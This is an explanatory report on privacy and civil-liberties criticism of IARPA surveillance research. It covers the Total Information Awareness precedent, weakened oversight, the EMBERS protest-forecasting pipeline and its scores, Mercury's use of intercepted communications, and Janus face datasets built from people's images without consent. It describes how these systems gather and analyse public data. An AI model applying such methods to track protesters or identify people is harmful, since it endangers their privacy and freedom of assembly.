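# Civil liberties and privacy criticisms of IARPA's surveillance research

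## What IARPA does, who criticises it and what safeguards it states

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the research funding agency of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It began work in 2007 and was modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It pays universities and companies for research that a single intelligence agency would probably find too risky or too slow to produce results. Much of that research, such as its work on quantum computing, is uncontroversial. Privacy groups and journalists object to a smaller set of programs, which forecast protests from news and public posts, recognise faces in ordinary photographs, identify people from far away, and model how people normally move so that software can flag unusual movement. Most of the argument is about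 who will later use these tools, on whom, and under which rules.

IARPA is open about the purpose of its research. In a general call for proposals, IARPA (2017) sought work that could give the country "an overwhelming intelligence advantage". The topics included forecasts of significant world events, analysis of social network data, techniques for tagging and tracking, and methods to "counter or influence attitudes, behavior or messaging". IARPA also sought ways to limit surveillance, including tools that find and mask personal information to prevent unauthorised collection, and methods that would let signals collectors aim at particular targets instead of gathering in bulk.

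### How a program runs

An idea often starts as a "seedling", a study of a year or less. If it looks promising, a program manager at IARPA writes a solicitation, formally called a Broad Agency Announcement, that invites proposals and sets out the program's goals, tests and limits. The winning teams, which IARPA calls performers, work in phases over several years. A separate test team, usually from a government laboratory or a non-profit research centre, scores their systems against targets fixed in advance, often on data the performers have not seen. IARPA can drop a team that falls short.

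The last step is transition, in which IARPA hands its results to an agency that may use them in operations. IARPA has no operational mission and does not deploy technology itself.

This division of labour makes it hard to say who is responsible. IARPA can truthfully say that it watches nobody. The performer built a research prototype. The agency that later uses the tool did not choose its training data or decide which errors were tolerable, and it answers only for following its own rules. Each can meet its obligations while nobody examines the whole path from training data to use. Once a performer publishes a paper or a benchmark dataset (a fixed collection of labelled examples for comparing systems), a police supplier or a foreign government can also use it without any handover from IARPA.

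IARPA's solicitations, papers and test scores are often public, so outsiders can usually establish what a program was meant to do and roughly how well it did it. The transfer of the resulting technology to intelligence agencies mostly happens out of public view. Critics therefore tend to base their arguments on what a system could do, while IARPA tends to base its own on the research it funded.

### Total Information Awareness and its aftermath

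Critics see a precedent in Total Information Awareness (TIA), the main project of the Information Awareness Office that DARPA opened in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. Its premise was that terrorists preparing an attack must travel, rent, buy and communicate, and that these transactions leave a recognisable trace. Analysts would imagine an attack, work out which transactions it required, and search databases for that combination. DARPA's diagrams of the system listed financial, medical, travel, housing, education and communications records among the possible inputs. The difficulty with this design is that the software has to search everyone's records to find the few people whose records fit the pattern.

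The office also ran Human Identification at a Distance, a project to recognise people by face and gait.

In 2003 Congress ended TIA but knowingly let some of the tools continue. In February it restricted the program and required specific congressional authorisation before anyone deployed TIA in the United States against Americans. In September it cut off the money in section 8131 of the Defense Appropriations Act for 2004, except for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism, described in a classified annex. It limited deployment of these tools to lawful military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

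James Bamford, a journalist known for his histories of the National Security Agency (NSA), says that IARPA descends from TIA, and parts of that claim hold up well. In 2006 Shane Harris reported in *National Journal*, from documents and intelligence sources, that two central TIA components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office housed at the NSA. One was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together, renamed Basketball. The other was Genoa II, a set of aids for analysts trying to anticipate attacks, renamed Topsail. When Senator Ron Wyden asked at a hearing that February whether Poindexter's work was continuing elsewhere, General Michael Hayden, then deputy director of national intelligence, offered to answer in closed session. The research office later became the Disruptive Technology Office, which IARPA absorbed in 2007.

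That establishes an institutional inheritance, but not that IARPA's later programs on protests, faces or movement grew out of TIA's code, data or contracts. No public document appears to trace such a connection. Human Identification at a Distance closely resembles IARPA's later work in its aims, but it was not among the few projects that Congress let DARPA keep when it closed Poindexter's office. For critics, the exception in section 8131 may be the more useful lesson of TIA. Congress's public vote against the surveillance program ended its name and budget line, but some of the work continued where few people could see it.

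### The critics and their charges

Several organisations make these criticisms. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) litigate and use records requests to obtain government documents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns on digital rights, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project concentrates on policing in New York, and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology has studied police face recognition in detail. Much of their work concerns the agencies and police forces that use surveillance, and IARPA appears in it as a sponsor of the underlying research. Investigative journalists have more often written about IARPA itself. Annie Jacobsen, who wrote a history of DARPA, told The Intercept in 2023 that IARPA's work on sensor-laden clothing, the SMART ePANTS program, would probably feed "the vast intelligence, surveillance,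 and reconnaissance systems of the future".

Critics make four recurring charges, one of which is the collection of data without consent. People who post a photograph or a complaint about the government agree to let others see it, but critics deny that this means agreeing to supply training material for intelligence software. IARPA's programs have relied heavily on open-source data, meaning information that anyone can obtain, so the charge applies to the research itself, whether or not any misuse follows.

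Critics also expect drift from foreign to domestic use. Software that forecasts a strike in one country or matches a face in one city will work on another with some retraining, so only legal limits keep it abroad. There is a documented precedent in a related field. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and some Americans' messages are collected with them. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI has acknowledged improperly searching that material for information on people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021. The searches involved no IARPA technology, but they make the fear of drift hard to dismiss because investigators used a foreign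 intelligence source on people caught up in domestic political unrest.

A chilling effect on protest is harder to prove. People who believe that software is recording their posts, faces or journeys may avoid lawful demonstrations, even if no official misuses the data. There is some evidence that surveillance has chilling effects in general. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in June 2013. But those readers were reacting to surveillance already in operation. The finding does not show that a research program most people have never heard of deters anyone from protesting, and any such effect would more likely follow deployment.

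The remaining criticism is secrecy. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concluded that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret. The group's research concentrated on Britain, and it offered its view of other countries as a suspicion. IARPA is more open than that, at least at the research stage, but its spokesperson Nicole de Haay told The Intercept that it does not disclose its funding figures. The values of two of the five SMART ePANTS contracts, about $22 million together, became public only because the Pentagon announced them.

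### The safeguards

De Haay also gave the broadest recent statement of IARPA's position. She told The Intercept that the agency's programs adhere to "strict civil liberties and privacy protection protocols" and that it carries out compliance reviews throughout its research. She did not name a protocol or describe what a review had found. No such review appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether one has ever changed or stopped a program.

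Behind the statement stand three sets of rules.

Congress requires ODNI to have a Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who reports directly to the director and heads what is now the Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy and Transparency. The officer's statutory duties include ensuring that new technologies sustain privacy protections and do not erode them, investigating complaints, and conducting privacy impact assessments where appropriate. In principle, these duties suit IARPA well because they cover technology before anyone deploys it. However, the officer's independence is weak because the officer and IARPA work for the same director.

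Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs intelligence work, restricts how agencies handle information about "US persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents. An agency may collect, keep or share such information only under procedures approved by the Attorney General, and only if it falls into a permitted category, such as publicly available information. The rules therefore still govern how an agency handles an American's public posts, but they give the poster no right to refuse.

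The same order forbids intelligence agencies from sponsoring research on human subjects except under the guidelines of the Department of Health and Human Services. In practice this means the Common Rule, the federal regulation that requires informed consent and ethics board review for much research on people. The award terms of IARPA's 2017 call included a "Human Use" clause. These rules give real protection to volunteers whom a performer films or measures, but much less to people whose data a performer downloads. How much protection the second group has depends partly on the date.

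| | Common Rule of 1991 | Revised Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Studies begun before 21 January 2019, unless the institution chose to switch | Studies begun on or after that date |
| Publicly available data | Exempt if the data already existed when the research began | Exempt for secondary research, with no requirement that the data already exist |
| Intelligence activities | No specific exclusion | "Authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence do not count as research |

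The Open Source Indicators program on forecasting unrest and the Janus program on face recognition both started under the 1991 version of the Common Rule. IARPA's more recent work on identifying people at a distance and on human movement falls under the revised version. Neither version defines "publicly available". Research on public posts may fall outside the rule without needing an exemption, because when a researcher only collects data about people, they count as human subjects only if the information is private and identifiable.

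The Common Rule's intelligence exclusion covers operations, so it does not generally exempt IARPA, which funds research. The exclusion matters when an agency starts using a finished tool and can determine for itself that the activity is operational. The Common Rule then no longer applies, leaving only the agency's own rules on Americans' information.

A less noticed provision limits what ethics boards consider even while the research is under way. Under both versions, a board should not weigh the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as a risk of the study. This is reasonable in medicine, because the boards exist to protect participants, but in surveillance research it excludes what critics worry about most. The exemptions for public data also mean that a performer can comply with both the human-subjects rules and the intelligence rules without addressing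 the complaint about consent, since it may use a public photograph or post without asking the person concerned.

### Oversight in late 2026

Outside supervision matters more if the internal safeguards rest largely on trust, and it has weakened since the start of 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency whose members can examine classified programs. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the Trump administration told its three Democratic members to resign. Two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused, and the administration fired them. Nextgov/FCW reported that by April 2026 Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left.

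The board still produces staff reports, under a policy the full board adopted in October 2024. In *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc told Hendrix that a lone member cannot issue reports or guidance in the board's name. When the staff published a largely favourable report on Section 702 in April 2026, Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU called it the product of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns". The board was also down to one voting member in March 2017, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

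LeBlanc and Felten sued. A district judge ruled the firings unlawful in May 2025 and ordered both men reinstated, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the order, finding that the government would probably win because Congress had not clearly limited the president's power to remove board members. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that in October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the Federal Trade Commission.

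That decision, issued on 29 June 2026, favoured the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that members of commissions that wield executive power, for example by issuing binding regulations or bringing lawsuits, can probably no longer be protected from removal. The privacy board does neither, since it reviews and advises, so its former members can still argue that they were protected. They would also have to overcome the appeals court's reading of the board's own statute. In mid-November, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) was still urging a ruling in their favour.

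Even a victory would not by itself revive the board. Felten's eligibility to serve ran out in January 2026, so only LeBlanc would return. The board had one member in April and needs three. The loss of a working board affects IARPA, but indirectly, because the board's mandate is counterterrorism and its best-known reports deal with surveillance authorities already in use. A working board would be more likely to examine an agency that had adopted an IARPA tool than the research that produced the tool.

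ODNI has been shrinking. Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, announced in August 2025 that she would cut the office by more than 40 per cent. In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 people in under a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 28 July he announced a further 30 per cent reduction amid a fifth and "near final" round of terminations, but did not disclose how many employees that round affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). It is therefore unclear how many people remain to review IARPA's programs for privacy, or how many IARPA staff remain to run them.

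IARPA has kept support in the Senate. The bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would abolish several ODNI posts and units, but not IARPA. It would give IARPA two new research tasks, on how the agencies' use of AI could cause inadvertent escalation and on how their systems interact with hostile ones. Other provisions relate to the critics' charges. One would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting intelligence on US persons. Another would require ODNI to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it, so Congress would learn of some transitions. The committee's summary mentions no requirement to make those reports public.

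## Forecasting protests from public data: Open Source Indicators and Mercury

In August 2011 IARPA invited proposals for Open Source Indicators (OSI), a three-year program to forecast riots, political crises, epidemics and other upheavals from public data. The theory was that populations change how they communicate, spend and travel before a big event, and that traces of the change appear in search queries, blog posts, traffic webcams and Wikipedia edits. According to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Program* (2011), funded teams would combine many of these weak traces to "beat the news" by issuing a warning before the press reported the event.

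In a notice published that July, IARPA (2011) said that OSI would fund no research on "U.S. events" or on "the identification or movement of specific individuals". ODNI's press announcement, *IARPA Announces New Research Program* (2011), went further by restricting the data researchers could use, not just what they could study. It said that because the methods dealt with populations, OSI "will not include information that identifies, geolocates, or tracks individuals".

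OSI's first test region was Latin America. Jason Matheny, who managed OSI and later directed IARPA, told bidders in his *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Proposers' Day Briefing* (2011) that the region was chosen because its 21 countries offered varied public data, a mix of quiet and turbulent politics, and good press coverage for checking forecasts. He also told them that OSI was research and not "an operational global watchboard".

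Three prime contractors competed: HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech's system, EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates), did best, and its team took on several members of the rival teams, as Goodman (2015) reported in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*. EMBERS is also the best documented of the three systems.

### How EMBERS worked

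From November 2012, EMBERS ran around the clock without human intervention, covering ten Latin American countries. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a four-stage pipeline.

In the first stage, ingestion, EMBERS collected tweets, news and blog feeds, public Facebook event pages, exchange rates and counts of people using Tor, software that hides a user's location and identity. Tweets could include the author's profile, and about 5 per cent of all tweets had a geotag recording the author's location.

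Enrichment then turned free text into data a model could count. Software identified the language, picked out the names of people, places and organisations, and converted relative dates to calendar dates, so that "tomorrow" in a message about a union meeting became 15 January 2013. It also estimated the place each tweet came from or referred to, using the geotag if there was one and otherwise the author's profile or the tweet's text.

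Five models worked separately on the results:

- The planned-protest model looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. A tweet counted only if people had retweeted it at least 20 times.
- The volume model counted several hundred protest-related words and phrases, along with the names of public figures and parties, and combined the counts with economic and other data.
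- Dynamic query expansion started from a few words such as "march" and learned which other words were appearing alongside them. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
- The cascade model followed a topic from one Twitter user to that user's followers and onward, to catch recruitment.
- The baseline model ignored current signals and projected recent history forward.

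In the last stage, selection, EMBERS merged duplicate alerts, filled in missing details from past patterns and suppressed alerts it rated as poor. It emailed the remaining alerts, about 40 a day, to IARPA. Each had an audit trail, which IARPA required, linking the alert to the messages it was based on.

### How well it forecast

An alert specified a date, a city, the section of the population involved and the type of event, along with a probability. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiled a monthly list of actual protests from newspapers, and the scorers matched alerts to it. A matched alert could earn one point for each of its four details:

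- Date: 1 minus the error in days divided by 7, with nothing for an error of a week or more.
- Place: one third for the right country, another for the right state and another for the right city.
- Event type: one third for forecasting unrest at all, another for the reason and another for whether it turned violent.
- Population: 1 if right, 0 if wrong.

Suppose EMBERS had forecast that teachers in Curitiba, in the Brazilian state of Paraná, would protest violently over wages on 10 March, and teachers then marched peacefully over wages in Londrina, in the same state, on 12 March. The date scores 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. The place scores 0.67 because the country and state are right. The event type also scores 0.67, since only the violence was wrong, and the population scores 1. The total is 3.05 out of 4.

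Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, set the yearly results beside IARPA's targets, shown here in brackets.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time, in days | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
| Precision: share of alerts that matched an event | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall: share of events that an alert matched | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
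| Mean quality score, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Mean probability score, for accurate confidence | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |

By month 36 EMBERS had beaten three of its targets and narrowly missed those for recall and quality. That was better than some scientists had expected. In 2011 Kalev Leetaru, a computer scientist who was applying to join OSI, said in Weinberger's *U.S. Spy Agency to Use Twitter to Forecast Unrest* that existing work was a long way from predicting a riot on a particular day.

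The scoring behind these figures was lenient, though. Under the basic matching rule in the 2014 paper, an alert could match any protest in the same country within a week of the predicted date, so a precision of 0.87 does not mean that 87 per cent of alerts had the right city or crowd. Lead time was measured to the newspaper report rather than to the protest itself, so an alert issued after the march had begun could in principle count as a forecast. The ten countries also had hundreds of protests a month, so even a crude projection from the previous three months did fairly well. EMBERS beat such a projection by about 0.4 quality points under the basic rule and by 1.0 under a stricter one that required the right area. The difference was small in a quiet month.

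Much of EMBERS's foresight came from reading what organisers had already announced, as its misses show. In June 2013, a rise in bus fares set off Brazil's largest protests in recent history. EMBERS missed the start but then tracked the growth, and about 68 per cent of its alerts in that period came from the planned-protest model. It forecast a national protest in Mexico for 1 December 2014 but failed to name the cities or capture the scale, perhaps because protesters wrote the date as a hashtag, #1Dmx, which the software could not read. In March 2015 it missed the surge when around a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. The team had recently changed its date-reading software and had adapted the Spanish rules to Portuguese only by translating them, which did not work well enough.

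Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS without social media. Recall fell by 33 per cent, but the average lead time rose by 30 per cent and the quality score by about 8 per cent, since calls to protest often appeared in traditional media. This bears on the complaint about consent, because a version limited to news and blogs would have missed more protests but still been useful. IARPA therefore had a trade-off to consider between coverage and the privacy of the people posting, but no public document appears to show that it considered it.

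### The charges against the record

The criticism began before IARPA had awarded a contract. Marc Rotenberg, then president of EPIC, told Markoff (2011), in *Government Aims to Build a 'Data Eye in the Sky'*, that the techniques were "double-edged" and would work as easily against political opponents in the United States as against foreign threats. His claim about the technology holds up reasonably well. The team later adapted EMBERS to Arabic-speaking countries, although a Raytheon BBN scientist said in 2015 that its forecasts there were "not there yet", and the United States has plenty of news and tweets. But Rotenberg was describing what the techniques could do, and no public evidence shows anyone using OSI's tools that way.

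David Price, an anthropologist who has written about academics' work with intelligence agencies, told Markoff that OSI gave him "Total Information Awareness flashbacks". Both programs aimed to search enormous quantities of data automatically, but TIA would have searched private records for individual suspects, while OSI searched public data for signs of group activity such as protests.

In 2012 the ACLU of Massachusetts published a more specific allegation in Privacy SOS's *Predicting the future at home?*. An anonymous source close to OSI said the US military intended to feed the finished system non-public data and use it to monitor the United States. The article conceded that one confidential source might not satisfy everyone. The claim about non-public data proved partly right in 2015, when IARPA invited proposals to apply OSI's approach to intercepted foreign communications, for research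 only. Nothing on the public record supports the claim about monitoring the United States.

In 2017 Bamford wrote of "precrime", a word from Philip K. Dick's fiction for arresting people over offences they have yet to commit, and pictured a system that catalogued everyone. His description goes well beyond the published design. EMBERS alerts had a field for a category such as labour, education or religious groups, but none for a suspect. The models estimated the chance of a gathering, not the chance that a given person would break the law. "Precrime" better describes what a repressive government might do with a forecast. Dan Braha, a complexity scientist at the University of Massachusetts, Dartmouth, told PBS's *The Inevitability of Predicting the Future* (2014) that if software predicted a protest in Iran or China, the authorities could "arrest people before it happens".

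### What the limit on identifying individuals covered

Names could still reach the output through the machine-written summaries that EMBERS could attach to alerts. Muthiah and colleagues print one from an alert that forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. It lists the "major players" as students, President Nicolás Maduro, an unnamed opposition leader and Leopoldo López, the opposition's best-known figure. López surrendered to the authorities in Caracas that day and spent more than three years in prison. Nothing suggests that EMBERS played any part in his arrest, but the example is uncomfortable because a protest forecast named the man the government wanted. The summary was also unreliable, since it dated one of Maduro's accusations to December 2014, ten months after the forecast protest.

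David Mares, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a principal investigator on EMBERS, told PBS that the law barred the teams from tracking individuals, with an exception for foreign public figures such as politicians. IARPA's notice contains no such exception. The two are easiest to reconcile if the notice is read literally, as a ban on research into identifying people. EMBERS used existing software to pick names out of text, so it did no such research. On that reading, the notice restricts what performers may develop but does not stop a name from appearing in an alert.

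People less prominent than López are harder to classify as public figures. A student whose call to march draws 20 retweets is not a politician, yet the team built the planned-protest model to find posts like hers. Her name might never appear in the alert, but the audit trail would lead an analyst to her message. IARPA had good reason to insist on audit trails, since analysts need to check why a system has raised an alarm. They also let analysts trace a forecast about a crowd to the account of someone in it. Mares acknowledged this to PBS, saying that the team was not looking for "Juanito in La Paz", but "if we wanted to find Juanito in La Paz, we could".

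ODNI's broader promise is harder to defend. A system that takes in user profiles and geotags does include information that can identify and geolocate individuals, even if its forecasts concern groups. In an interview for Corrin's *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable* (2015), Matheny described OSI's data as anonymised, but his examples were symptom searches and cancelled dinners and flights, and the description does not fit tweets.

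### The developers' defence

Muthiah and colleagues accept that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse their forecasts. In their defence, they argue that protests show a government which grievances people care about most, because marching takes effort and sometimes courage, while elections are rarely about one issue and answering a pollster takes little effort. A government that sees a protest coming can address the grievance in time, and the organisers may then call the march off, which spares everyone the disruption. They add that dictatorships often collapse, instead of negotiating a transition, because their rulers lack credible information about what citizens feel, which forecasts might supply. They say safeguards should come from "developing transparent and accountable democratic systems, not outlawing science".

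The first part of this argument contains a tension. If protests inform a government because protesting takes effort, a government that responds to online calls for protest is responding to something almost as easy as answering a poll. Organisers would soon learn to rely more on posts and hold fewer marches. Even so, the argument is reasonable for governments that voters can remove, because they have some incentive to address the complaint and face political consequences if they act against the protesters instead.

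The argument that forecasts help governments address grievances is much weaker for governments that are not accountable. To settle a grievance, a ruler mainly needs to know what it is. The date, the city and the group involved, all of which an EMBERS alert contained, are more useful for deploying police or making arrests. They are also useful for warning travellers and protecting embassies, which is how Ramakrishnan justified the work to Goodman. The recommended safeguard is also unavailable where abuse is most likely, because those countries lack accountable institutions. One possible reply is that dictators already have informers and control the telephone network, so they would learn little from software that analyses Twitter posts. If so, forecasts are less dangerous than critics suppose, but also less likely to encourage dictators to reform.

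American agencies might also share a forecast with a repressive ally. The ACLU of Massachusetts asked what the US government would have done with advance warning of the Egyptian revolution of 2011, and thought it easy to imagine US officials helping Hosni Mubarak's government prevent it. This is speculation, but the limits IARPA announced that year restricted research and did not address who might receive a forecast. Karen Greenberg, director of the Center on National Security at Fordham University, told Goodman that legal and ethical rules must be set at the start of such projects, because the government later says it depends on the projects and cannot dismantle them.

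### Mercury: from public posts to intercepted communications

The best defence of OSI was that it used only public data. That defence did not apply to IARPA's next forecasting program, Mercury, which applied the same approach to foreign signals intelligence (SIGINT), meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. IARPA's *Mercury Proposers' Day Conference* (2015) explains that IARPA turned to SIGINT because public data are often late, inaccurate or missing. IARPA wanted to forecast political crises, disease outbreaks, terrorism and military action in Arabic-speaking countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts Mercury Program funding opportunity* (2015) reproduced parts of the solicitation, which called for automatically sampling intercepts and extracting keywords, geotags and timestamps that correlate with the behaviour of groups.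 IARPA planned to run the program from January 2016 to January 2019.

IARPA kept OSI's bans on research into US events and specific individuals, and every Mercury forecast would again have an audit trail. IARPA also said Mercury would use only "existing foreign SIGINT data", and only for research. Kristen Jordan, the program's manager, told The Cipher Brief's *Predictive Analytics* that Mercury was a "natural follow on" to OSI. She gave the example of an epidemic, which might show up when a population's communications stop changing location while hospitals grow busier. IARPA later studied ordinary movement directly in its HAYSTAC program.

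Privacy advocates had told Markoff in 2011 that they feared OSI's techniques would be adapted for clandestine use in this way. From their point of view, Mercury gave up the main safeguard, the reliance on public data, because people who discuss a protest on the telephone have not chosen to publish what they say, as people who tweet about it have. Outsiders also lost most of their ability to check the work. They can read what EMBERS collected and how it scored, but IARPA classified part of Mercury's research, and they cannot inspect the intercepts. A ban on studying US events does not guarantee that the data contain no Americans' messages, because foreign collection picks up some of them, as Section 702 shows. It is not publicly known whether Mercury's data included any.

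The word "existing" offers some reassurance, since it means that the program would not order new interception. But Mercury's methods relied on "volume, rather than depth", so a system that worked well would give agencies a reason to collect and keep more data. That is in tension with IARPA's 2017 call for ways to gather less in bulk. Jordan also told The Cipher Brief that analysts could use forecasts to "cue or focus" other information gathering on the ground, and that the tools might detect the "tipping point of radicalization" in a group. Forecasts could therefore lead to closer surveillance of particular people, even if the forecasts themselves identify nobody.

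IARPA wanted to predict peaceful protest, among other things. In July 2018 it opened the Mercury Challenge, a public competition to forecast military activity in eight countries and disease in Saudi Arabia. IARPA also asked entrants to forecast counts of non-violent civil unrest in Jordan and Egypt, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Mercury Challenge to develop innovative forecasts*.

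### Later use

No public document appears to show an agency using either program's tools to monitor protest in the United States. There is some evidence that agencies used EMBERS for other purposes. Its researchers told PBS in 2014 that it played no part in day-to-day intelligence work, but a year later Ramakrishnan told Goodman that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using its alerts, and Matheny said that more than a dozen agencies received regular updates on the research. Muthiah and colleagues describe analysts from several branches of government who used the alerts, some to find events worth a closer look and others to study a single country. What they did as a result is unknown. Even less is known about Mercury's use. IARPA's *Mercury* page gives the program's aims but no results, and neither its scores nor any transition to an operational agency appears to be public.

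EMBERS continued after OSI ended. The team has extended it to mass migration, cyberattacks and traffic incidents, according to Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025). Chang-Tien Lu, one of the developers of EMBERS, said in the same article that many companies now offer to gather and process this kind of information at scale. The limits IARPA set in 2011 applied to the research it funded, so they do not bind a police force or a foreign ministry that buys a similar service.

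## Face recognition and the use of people's images without consent: Janus

The purpose of Janus, the face recognition program IARPA ran from 2014 to 2020, was to identify individuals, which IARPA barred its forecasting programs from researching. Software of the time worked well on passport photos and mugshots, in which a well-lit face looks straight at the camera, but often failed on less controlled images. Mark Burge, the program's manager, wanted software that could work with such images. In *Janus Proposers' Day*, his briefing to bidders, Burge (2013) gave the example of the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier, when investigators faced thousands of images from phones and security cameras.

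Existing systems handled video by choosing the best frame and comparing it with mugshots, which wasted the rest of the footage. The teams funded under Janus were to build software that would find a person's face in every available photo and video and combine the views into one model, allowing for changes in age, angle, lighting and expression. When an analyst submitted pictures of an unknown person, the software would build a model from them and list the closest matches among the models already stored. The analyst would decide whether any of the matches was right.

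IARPA's *Janus* says that with this method, "data volume now becomes an integral part of the solution". As with Mercury, this gives an agency a reason to collect more data, in the form of pictures of everyone it might want to find.

The targets became stricter with each phase. By the last phase, software comparing two sets of pictures had to recognise the same person 85 per cent of the time, while wrongly matching different people no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. That is demanding for a single comparison, but errors add up in a search. Checking one face against a million strangers at that rate would produce about 100 false matches, and the software would still miss the right person 15 per cent of the time. A system that only just met the target could help an analyst with time to check a list by hand, but it could not reliably track everyone who walked past a camera.

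### The benchmark datasets

To measure progress, IARPA needed pictures as difficult for software as those found in real use. Earlier collections had relied on an ordinary face detector to find the faces, so they contained mostly faces that software could already handle. *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (Klare, Klein and colleagues, 2015) introduced a replacement, IARPA Janus Benchmark A (IJB-A). Staff at Noblis, a government contractor, chose the people and searched the web for pictures of them. Paid crowd workers then marked the faces by hand. Two larger versions followed, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, distributed all three to researchers.

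| | IJB-A | IJB-B | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2015 | 2017 | 2017 |
| People | 500 | 1,845 | 3,531 |
| Photos | 5,712 | 11,754 | 21,294 |
| Videos | 2,085 | 7,011 | 11,779 |

The video count for IJB-C comes from NIST's manual for the dataset, *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (2017). Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin who investigates face datasets, counted 11,799 videos.

IJB-C contains eight tests. In some, the software must decide whether two sets of pictures show the same person, and in others it must group faces by identity. In another, it must find every face in a collection of images and search for each in a gallery of known people, which according to the manual "resembles the operational workflow performed in practice today". Noblis therefore modelled parts of this research dataset on the work of agencies that search for people.

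### The people in IJB-C

In February 2019 Harvey texted his friend Jillian York, who works for the EFF, to ask whether she knew she was in IJB-C. She did not. The Financial Times told her story that year in an investigation that The Irish Times republished as *Who's using your face?*. The dataset held nearly a dozen images of her, taken between 2008 and 2015. Some came from videos of her talks, including some on digital privacy. Two were a friend's photographs of her fooling around at closed meetings.

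The dataset also included three members of the EFF's board, an Al Jazeera journalist and at least three Middle Eastern political activists, one of them an Egyptian scientist who had joined the 2011 Tahrir Square protests. Harvey and LaPlace (2021) also list the artist Ai Weiwei and the journalist Jeremy Scahill in *IARPA Janus Benchmark C*, and found 41 frames of York from a single lecture.

Noblis does not seem to have picked activists for their politics. According to *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* (Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues, 2017), the company built the previous version by ranking candidate names by how many videos a search returned, then downloading material under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others copy and reuse a work. That method favours people who often speak in public and whose hosts publish the recordings under open licences. Digital rights campaigners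 fit that description unusually well, but so do politicians and film stars. The YouTube channels that supplied the most videos include those of an Italian political party, the World Economic Forum and several Bollywood fans.

The dataset also came with a file giving each person's name. The tests do not need names, since a number can mark two pictures as showing the same person. Names do help to catch errors, and the manual lists dozens of corrections, such as two entries for the Dutch queen that Noblis had to merge. But anyone with a copy of the dataset also has a small gallery of 3,531 named people, and could use it to identify York in a new photograph.

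### The argument over consent

Noblis relied on the licences. Klare and colleagues counted "clear authority for re-distribution" among the merits of IJB-A, because researchers had often shared earlier datasets without it. This is reasonable as a point about copyright, although the IJB-C manual does not guarantee that the material infringes nobody's rights. Harvey and LaPlace argue that the use of YouTube videos clearly broke the site's terms, but the Google statements they cite date from 2020 and 2021, after Noblis had finished.

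The licence defence is weak because the licence comes from whoever made the picture. York's friend could give away his copyright in a photograph of her, but he could not consent on her behalf to its use in a face recognition test. Ryan Merkley, then chief executive of Creative Commons, wrote in March 2019 that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" and that such questions belonged to public policy. Dave Maass, an investigative researcher at the EFF, accepted that the practice might be legal but objected to it on moral grounds, wondering whether building a dataset to train surveillance technology was "the same as conducting surveillance yourself".

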